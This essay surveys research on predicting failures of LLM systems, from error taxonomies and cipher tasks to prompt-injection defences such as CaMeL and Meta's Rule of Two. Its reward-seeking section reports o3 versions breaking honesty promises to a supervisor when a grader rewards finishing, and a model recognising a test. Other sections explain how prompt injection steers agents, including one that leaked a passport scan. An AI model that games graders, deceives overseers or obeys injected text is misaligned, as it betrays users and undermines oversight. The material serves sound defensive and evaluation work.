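Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, complain that someone who has read MAST still can't tell from a system's specification which of the 14 modes it is most likely to show. They think a reader could predict this from a specification that stated exactly who talks to whom, who decides, how the system combines answers and when it stops. They expect each arrangement to have its own typical failures. In a pipeline, for example, an early mistake would carry through to the end, and in a group that has to reach consensus, differences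 of opinion would disappear.

They tested the idea by having five arrangements of the same model forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from a prediction market. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. It has three components:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

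Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, so a lower figure is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who gives every question the average probability can have perfect reliability but no resolution. The researchers expected roughly this result from a group forced to agree.

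They published a prediction for each arrangement before the experiment, which is the kind of trial a failure list needs. Three of the five predictions were right, but if each had an even chance of being right, guessing would do at least that well half the time. No difference between two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also measured the quality of forecasts, not MAST's modes, so the link between a specification and those modes is still a proposal.

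### How long would a complete list be?

AdaMAST's approach makes sense if no general list of failures can ever be complete but each system has only a limited number of ways to fail. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that both are true.

In open-ended use, people keep bringing new tasks, tools and sources of information. If these can always produce a failure that no existing remedy addresses, then no finite set of remedies can cover every failure. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the proof adds little.

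The claim about fixed deployments is more useful to a designer. Arbuzov and colleagues define a deployment by its tasks, data formats, users, sources of information, policies, standard of success, length of workflow and period of time. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is one deployment, and reviewing contracts from several is another. Within a deployment, they expect a small number of failures to recur and new ones to become steadily harder to find:

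number of modes found ≤ A + σ ln T

Here T is the number of failures observed, and A and σ are constants. The number of modes also can't exceed the total that the deployment has. If discovery keeps close to this limit, finding five more modes means multiplying the number of observed failures by e^(5/σ). The researchers use σ = 1.85 for planning, which gives

e^(5 / 1.85) = e^2.70 ≈ 15

A team that had found 12 failure modes in 200 failures would need to examine about 3,000 failures to find 17 modes, and about 44,000 to find 22. On these figures, the team would do better to fix the common failures than to keep looking for rare ones.

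Arbuzov and colleagues make clear that the logarithm is an assumption. They mention an alternative, Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. Under that law, the number of modes would grow roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so going from 17 modes to 22 would take only (22/17)² ≈ 1.7 times as many failures, not 15. Counting the modes found as failures accumulate in one deployment would help decide between the two, but they say this test has yet to be done.

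The value of σ is also doubtful, because it depends on how finely someone chose to divide the failures. One of the main sources for σ is ErrorAtlas, from *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), which is based on about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 sets of questions. A language model gave a short label to the first major error in each answer, then grouped the labels into 17 categories, from "logical reasoning error" to "unit conversion error".

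The number 17 depends partly on the settings. The model had instructions to aim for 25 categories and produce no more than that. The method can also divide each category twice more, so counting the lower levels would give a much longer list. For example, "missing required element" includes missing details of context, which in turn include missing background. The same method produced only five categories for MMLU-Pro alone, although that question set covers subjects from physics to history.

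The number of categories the model uses has a large effect on the result. If A is zero, σ is the number of categories divided by ln T, which is about 1.9 for 17 categories and 7,000 failures. If the model had sorted the same failures into 25 categories, σ would be 2.8, and finding five more modes would require about six times as many failures. If it had sorted them into only five, σ would be 0.56, and finding five more modes would require about 7,000 times as many.

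Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked whether the categories were stable. Their method reproduced 88% of them with a larger sample and reworded instructions, but only 52% with a smaller sample and a different model, where factual errors no longer had their own category. The broad outline of the list seems fairly stable, but the number of categories is weak evidence for a law about how many kinds of failure exist.

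Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish the underlying failures from the labels researchers choose, and both from the remedies. In their proof, two failures count as different only if they need different remedies, which would be a sensible rule for a designer. Giving a model a calculator can address errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion, so these three ErrorAtlas categories might count as one. But the published figures behind σ are counts of labels.

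AdaMAST offers some support for the idea that one system's list stays short. Lists for a mathematics system had 13 codes when the method used five traces, 17 with ten, 16 with 20 and 21 with 40. But the same model wrote all four lists under the same instructions, so a tendency to write lists of a certain length could also explain why they grew so little. The longest list was also no more useful than the shortest. The search program reached 60% on the problems with the shortest list and 57% with the longest.

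An accurate list stays accurate only while the system stays the same. In the search on Olympiad problems, the program kept redesigning the agents. By the 92nd round, 12 of 28 codes had stopped appearing, and AdaMAST had revised the list three times. Microsoft had to revise its own list after a year. Under Arbuzov and colleagues' definition, a new tool or group of users can be enough to create a different deployment, and the designer would then have to start collecting failures again.

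## Can knowledge of how a model was trained predict its errors?

If designers could predict some of a model's failures from how it was trained, they would have less need to collect failures again after every change. Norman did something similar for people when he derived the capture error from a theory of how they carry out practised actions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach with language models in *Embers of Autoregression*.

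McCoy and colleagues start from the problem that a system developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to remember places well. They do beat scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds, in tests of spatial memory. For a language model of 2023, the main problem was predicting the next word in internet text. Developers also trained such models to suit people's preferences, but McCoy and colleagues set that phase aside because it was much shorter.

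They predicted that a model would do worse on a task that is rare in its training text than on an equally simple one that is common. They also expected it to do worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even if the task has only one right answer. An improbable question should also lower accuracy, but less than an improbable answer does.

The prediction about answers comes from Bayes' rule:

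P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. When only one answer fits, the second factor shouldn't matter, but it can because a model estimates fit imperfectly and gives some wrong answers a fit above zero. Suppose a model gives the right but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but ordinary sentence a fit of 0.1, and the ordinary sentence is 20 times as common. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the model would choose the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

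### Ciphers and other odd jobs

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoding method is the same for every shift, but some shifts are much more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and a shift of one is the obvious textbook example.

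GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each remaining shift. If the difficulty came from counting along the alphabet, a shift of two should have been easier than a shift of three.

The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of the least probable ones, which the researchers made by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the word order. In one sentence of intermediate probability, GPT-4 changed the made-up name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

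McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Making an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Writing in a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented relative of it | 13% |
| Applying a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
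| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. The theory therefore predicts that reversing the order will affect alphabetical sorting but make little difference to sorting numbers. As the theory predicted for numbers, GPT-4 sorted them correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

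It was less accurate about the three common shifts. A shift of 13 is by far the most common of them in the web text the researchers counted, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. A designer without access to the training text also has to estimate how common a task is from some other collection. The researchers chose tasks they expected to be hard, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than those most users would have met.

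### A slip or a missing skill?

"Annabeth" closely resembles a capture error, like that of Norman's driver, who went home out of habit instead of to the fish shop. GPT-4 had to produce an unfamiliar name but gave a real one that begins with the same letters. In both cases a common response replaced a rare one, so a designer can predict the direction of the error.

GPT-4 hardly ever decoded a sentence with a shift of two, whereas the driver knows the way to the fish shop and usually gets there. The model's failure is closer to a missing skill than to a slip, at least when it had to answer straight away. McCoy and colleagues say that more elaborate prompts can raise accuracy substantially, and they claim only that some cases are harder for models than others.

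Norman's rule for capture errors, to keep command sequences from overlapping, doesn't help here because a designer can't choose which names people will put in their messages. But the theory does suggest giving the job to something that ignores how probable the answer is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) mention running Python code as one possibility in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, a follow-up on a newer model. A model could write a short program that decodes the cipher and handles "Annathon" as easily as "Annabeth".

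### What reasoning training changed

OpenAI's o1, the newer model, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Under the theory, rewarding correct reasoning should make o1 better at ciphers and sorting, but some of the old error pattern should remain because o1 had probably also spent a long time learning to predict text.

McCoy and colleagues found both. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ran from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Its worst result was nearly as good as GPT-4's best with a shift of 13, but the gap between worst and best was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. (GPT-4 had less room to fall.)

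Task rarity mattered much less than before. For example, o1 scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on acronyms formed from the second letters of words. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the sentence was probable, but did worse with 12 when the sentence was improbable.

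On ciphers and acronyms, o1 also produced far more reasoning text for the rare version than for the common one, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both. On the other three tasks, it produced about the same amount for both versions. When a rare task takes more reasoning text, users may notice a delay or a higher bill before they notice any errors.

These results are for a model from September 2024, and its scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of the far more capable models of 2026. If a current model decodes every sentence correctly, the original test can't show whether the effect has gone or has become too small to see. Finding out would require making the tasks harder again or measuring the length of the model's reasoning text. The prediction is also hard to refute, because it concerns only which of two cases will be harder. A designer can use it to decide to test unusual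 names before ordinary ones, but not to estimate how often a model will get either wrong.

### Rating what a task requires

Rarity is only one thing that makes a task hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe. Five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or more. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

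The scale for bundled work is meant to keep long questions from being mistaken for deep ones. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right and a test counts ten of them as a single question, the model will get the whole question right only about 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, which would make its arithmetic look much worse than it is.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues also gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted how success changed as the demand rose, and they summarised the results as a profile of each model's abilities. In their four-scale example, comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands gives both a forecast of failure and a reason for it. A system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail on a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task requires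 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2.

An average score is much less informative. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics test, but that figure doesn't identify which ones it would fail, even if some are obviously harder than others.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, to estimate from a question's ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They compared it with assessors that used the wording of the question, including fine-tuned language models. The ratings gave better forecasts, and the advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the assessor's training data, which is the situation a designer usually faces. These forecasts may still not be reliable enough to act on, and the number of false alarms would depend on how often the model fails at the designer's own tasks.

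The profiles also reflect how developers built the models. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason were better at logic, quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, understanding other people. A designer choosing a small reasoning model could therefore expect it to struggle more with obscure facts than with logical reasoning.

*Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to pick smaller sets of test questions, with GPT-4o doing the rating. This suggests that other researchers find the ratings useful, but choosing test questions is different from forecasting failures on a new product.

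The scales mainly predict whether a model will fail, and are much less useful for predicting how. If a law firm's AI assistant receives a question that requires more logical reasoning than it can do, it might misread a clause, invent a precedent or refuse to answer, and the firm would want a different safeguard for each. The predictions are still enough for some decisions. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them to choose which model should handle a question, or to reject a question when failure would have serious consequences.

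### What the grader rewards

A theory based on predicting text covers less of a model's training now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to do what they expect the grader to reward, even when their users or developers want something else. They call this reward-seeking.

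*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a game-playing system spun a boat in circles because that earned points, but the system did not know that a grader existed. A model that considers rigging a test, and decides against it only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking anything.

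Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Any difference in how the copies then behaved on the same task showed how much the model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader.

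The researchers could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models can recognise that as a test. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the way users were said to prefer.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

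| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often without any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. It broke the promise less often after reading that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty was therefore easy to elicit, but seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

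Fourteen coding tests gave a similar result for harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of other authorities, though more strongly in some tests than in others. When the documents gave the conflicting preferences of two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little, so the late model had probably not just become more responsive to documents in general.

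Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the reward-hacking version.

These results suggest that if a grader checks only whether the work gets finished, more training may produce an agent that breaks any promises that stand in the way. Reading the agent's reasoning would catch only some of this behavior. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in about 30% of runs but acted to satisfy it in about 40%.

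The forecast doesn't hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to know which difference mattered. Still, the result means that knowing a model went through reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict that it will seek reward.

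### More varied training

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The number of tasks a model was trained on might help predict its errors, because it affects how much practice the model gets at each one. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across tasks. With ten tasks, it gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn a separate method for every one. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten attempts at each, which may be too few. But working out what the grader scores highly and doing that could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts, however many tasks there are.

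The hypothesis comes with a deliberately simplified mathematical model of training. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is rare at the start. The boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line when variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic scales. This means that if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor compensates.

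Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework against several kinds of real training runs. These checks support using it to measure what makes a trait spread, but they do not in themselves test the hypothesis about variety. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on narrower and wider ranges of tasks, then measuring reward-seeking in each. The o3 experiment does not do this, because it followed a single run as it got longer.

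If the hypothesis is right, designers may need different remedies for distribution shift and reward-seeking. A common remedy for distribution shift is to train on more varied data, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score well on the new tasks too. More varied training data might even encourage reward-seeking.

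The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more thoroughly tested forecast, which borrows from population genetics. It uses two facts about a behaviour: how common it is before reinforcement learning begins, and how much the reward favours it. For the reward itself, the formula is

rate of gain = constant × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts. If half the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0, σ is 0.5. If only one attempt in a hundred earns 1, σ is about 0.1, and the reward starts to rise at a fifth of the speed. If every attempt earns the same, there is nothing to select and the reward doesn't rise at all.

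Beam's developers estimated the constant from one training run, then used the formula to forecast gains across 318 runs. The correlation between forecast and actual gains was 0.79, so the forecasts accounted for roughly 62% of the variation. The developers also report that the method accurately predicted how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

This nearly meets the test of prediction, but mainly for the people training the model. They have to think of a behaviour before they can measure how common it is, and need access to the half-trained model. A company that builds a product on someone else's finished model usually has neither the measurements nor the reward function.

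### Wrong answers from people and models

If models made the same errors as people, designers could reuse the categories of human error and avoid much of this work. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people and models on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

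In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

The researchers began with a short program for the correct rule of each puzzle. A language model generated small edits to the program, such as replacing "least common" with "rightmost", and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that someone had given. They found such programs for 49% of the human errors they examined, and for between 51% and 63% of the errors from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

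When they made errors, both people and models tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one and fitted only some of the examples. The most common error for both was using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. It made up 45% of the human errors that the programs reproduced, and between 43% and 64% of the models' errors on a smaller set of puzzles. Models that reasoned more, or were more accurate, simplified less.

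In the two strongest setups, model errors were hard to tell from human ones. The researchers trained classifiers to guess from the edits whether a person or a model had made an error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on these two setups, which was not reliably better than guessing, and between 0.68 and 0.77 on the weaker ones.

People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates across 400 puzzles had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between different model setups. A designer who had watched people struggle with the puzzles would know roughly what a model's errors might look like, but not much about which puzzles it would fail. Another model's results would predict that better.

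When people settled on a rule that fitted only some of the examples, it was more likely to fit those at the beginning than those at the end. Only one of the four model setups showed the same preference. Someone designing the puzzles for people might therefore put the most informative example first, but there is less reason to expect that change to help models.

The comparison also leaves out most slips. LeGris and colleagues wanted to study errors in working out the rule, which are called mistakes in research on human error, so they removed answers that seemed to come from carelessness in filling in the grid. Their results therefore give little support for borrowing the capture error or the postcompletion error, the human categories with the clearest explanations.

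The same wrong answer can also have different causes. LeGris and colleagues point out that their programs describe the rule someone applied, not how they arrived at it. Cash machines that return the card before the cash prevent forgotten cards because people forget the last step once they have what they came for. An agent might skip its last step because no grader ever checked it, in which case reordering the steps could make no difference.

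## Which failure categories have produced design rules that work?

A cash machine that returns the card before the cash stops even inattentive customers from leaving their card behind. Designers of AI systems have a few comparable rules, and the clearest are defences against prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any e-mail or web page it has to read as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong part, but nothing guarantees that it will treat a sentence in an e-mail as information instead of an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the typed text to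 the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so designers have to enforce the separation in the software around it.

Telling the model what to ignore is easier but less effective. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives figures for GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time with no defence, 41.7% when the prompt marked the untrusted text, and 27.8% when it repeated the user's request. Repeating the request also helped the agent complete more tasks when there was no attack (85.5% instead of 72.6%), so it is worth doing anyway.

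A separate program that checked each action against fixed rules cut the attacks' success rate to 0.79% without reducing the number of tasks completed. But the researchers tested these rules by replaying recorded runs, so attackers could not adapt to them.

### Six patterns and a rule of two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will sometimes obey malicious text, and tries to make this harmless. Its guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways of building agents that follow this rule to some degree.

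| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
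| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then calls the tools and other models | Change the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

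For example, a user might ask an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two steps before it opens the calendar: read today's entries, then send them to John Doe's address. A malicious calendar entry could fill the email with nonsense, but it couldn't add a third step or change the address.

The patterns work by making the agent less flexible. For example, they prevent it from carrying out whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, even when the user asks it to.

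Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to remember. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check on its actions. The agent that sent a customer's passport scan to a stranger while booking a hotel had all three, because it could read web pages, access the scan and send e-mail. Its designer could have limited it to trusted pages, denied it access to the scan, or required the customer to confirm each message.

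This rule does well on the test of prediction because a designer can apply it to a specification before anyone builds the agent. It doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, and Meta gives no measurements of how much the rule reduces attacks. It also doesn't cover spam, hallucination or the agent's own mistakes. Meta warns that a user may confirm a request blindly, as people do with "Are you sure?" boxes.

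### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a check on where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works. In an example adapted from that paper, a user asks an agent to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
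2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and labels the messages with their source and with who is allowed to read them.
3. Another model, which has no tools, finds the address in the messages. The interpreter stores the address and marks it as untrusted. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy accepts only recipients from trusted sources, the interpreter refuses to send the message.

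A malicious message in the channel can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the channel. This guarantee doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. The last step is still needed because the malicious message could lead the second model to extract the wrong address. But that step also blocks the outgoing message when the address really is Bob's, and the user then has to supply the address or choose a looser policy.

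CaMeL can interfere with ordinary work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, under either CaMeL or the researchers' extension of it. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a security policy, which was a false alarm in the sense that nobody was attacking. The researchers did not run the same model without a defence, so the 22 failures may have little to do with CaMeL.

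*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without the defence in a harder setting, where agents operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. The planning model must write the whole plan without seeing the screen, so it has to include branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo.

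| Agent using the small model UI-TARS | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No defence | 24.4% |
| CaMeL design, one attempt | 22.0% |
| CaMeL design, best of three attempts | 29.0% |

Foerster and colleagues emphasise the 29.0% figure, which allows three attempts, but an ordinary user gets only one, and nobody may know which of the three succeeded. The 22.0% figure comes from counting their single-attempt results in the same way, which treats 30 tasks that have no automatic check as successes. On this count, the defence lowers the small model's score very little.

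CaMeL reduced task completion more for a stronger model. On 109 tasks, apparently those that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five. This comparison may overstate the loss a little, since an undefended agent would probably also fail some of these tasks on a second run. Success depended mostly on the quality of the planning model, so the loss might be smaller with today's models. The defence also used nearly twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that users pay for).

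The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, but not which of the planned branches it follows, so misleading screen content can still steer it into the wrong one. With typed tools, a policy can check the recipient of an e-mail. A click could log in or delete a file, and its coordinates don't show which. Foerster and colleagues tried two more checks, one against the page's underlying code and one using other models, but each failed against some of the researchers' own attacks.

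*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some of the language's features make it hard to prove how information flows. The paper also explains why a sandbox alone isn't enough. If the sandbox permits e-mail, an agent that obeys malicious text can send private data in a normal-looking message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the data came from.

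### Catching a forgotten last step

CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about something the agent should do later. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, rather like TAFEI's diagram of a vending machine, and a standard verification tool searches every path for a violation. One of their rules, for an agent that handles security alerts, is

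Always (ticket created ⇒ eventually (ticket resolved or passed to the response team))

An agent that handles an alert but leaves the ticket open has made an error very similar to a postcompletion error. The designer doesn't need to know why the agent skipped closing the ticket. The checker rejects the plan, gives the planning model an example of a path that breaks the rule, and prompts it for a new plan.

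The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the test shows what the method can do but not how often agents make such errors. CaMeLoT also caught faulty plans written by a model, including one where the user had said that time was short and asked the model to skip the approval.

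Such a check is only as reliable as its rules. It also treats a step as done once the plan includes it, even if the tool then fails. It sometimes has to assume the worst about loops or unknown data, which can block a safe plan. Still, it handles accidents and attacks the same way, unlike Microsoft's lists and ATLAS.

### Sums and formats

Some errors disappear when ordinary software takes over the step where the model fails. A model that has to multiply 1,847 by 362 can write the calculation as a line of code and run it, and the answer will be 668,614 every time. When a report needs many calculations, this is worthwhile even if the model seldom makes mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a calculator also handles counting and unit conversion, which makes the remedy more useful.

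Code execution removes errors of calculation but not errors in reading the problem or choosing the formula. The agent in the MAST traces that entered 20 fish as costing $20 would still have reached a wrong total with exact arithmetic. A designer who groups all of these errors as "mathematics errors" will probably expect too much from code execution.

Format errors have a similar remedy, constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Constrained decoding removes any continuation that would break the required format before the model chooses. Suppose a program accepts only "paid" or "unpaid" as the status of an invoice, and the model gives these probabilities (the values are invented):

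| Continuation | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.6 | 0 |
| paid | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| unpaid | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The program will now always receive a status it can read, unless the model runs out of space before finishing. But without the constraint, the model would most likely have reported that the status was unclear, and now it will probably report that the invoice is paid. The constraint has replaced an error that would have stopped the program with one that may go unnoticed. The designer can fix this by permitting "unclear" as a value, but doing so requires knowing that format and content can fail separately.

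The same constraint is useful against prompt injection. In the map-reduce pattern, a model that reads an untrusted file can return only a yes or no, or perhaps a number, so it cannot pass an instruction to the next model.

### When more reasoning doesn't help

A category can also help a designer choose between existing remedies. Letting a model reason for longer often helps when it makes mistakes, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of error for which it works much less well.

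The test has 544 simple questions in families of four. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on every repeated try.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning improved results far less on visual questions than on those involving text and symbols. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives a finer breakdown, in which 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects.

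The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 316 of the 544 include an image. Even if every other error came from a text-only question, however, the number of errors per question would still be about twice as high for questions with images:

(0.73 / 316) / (0.27 / 228) ≈ 1.95

The questions were also ones that at least one model had already got wrong, and the researchers wanted failures that would surprise people, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a model will misread an ordinary photograph. They are better evidence about remedies. A team can reasonably pay for more reasoning if its product makes errors on text, but should try something else first if the product miscounts objects in pictures.

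One option is to give the model tools for looking more closely, which has had mixed results so far. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can run code and inspect the images. The best score was 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although the Claude model made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. These results suggest that models still make many mistakes after a long inspection, but because they compare different models, they don't show that a given model would do just as well with fewer tool calls.

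Where possible, it is safer to avoid using the image. An agent that needs the figures in a chart can read the spreadsheet behind it, which makes the perceptual error impossible. This doesn't work for photographs of objects such as coffee mugs, which have no underlying data to read.

Establishing that an error is perceptual also takes some care. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which found consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy, notes that scores on many image tests mix perception with language, background knowledge and reasoning. A model can see a road sign correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, in which case more reasoning may be the right remedy.

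### Why hallucination has no single remedy

Hallucination is one of the best-known failure categories, but it hasn't led to a rule comparable to the Rule of Two. The reason is that it groups errors by how they look to the user, who sees a confident statement that turns out to be false. Several of the failures already described would qualify:

| False statement | Probable cause | Change that might prevent it |
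|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decodes "Annathon" as "Annabeth" | A common word displaces a rare one | Run code to decode the cipher |
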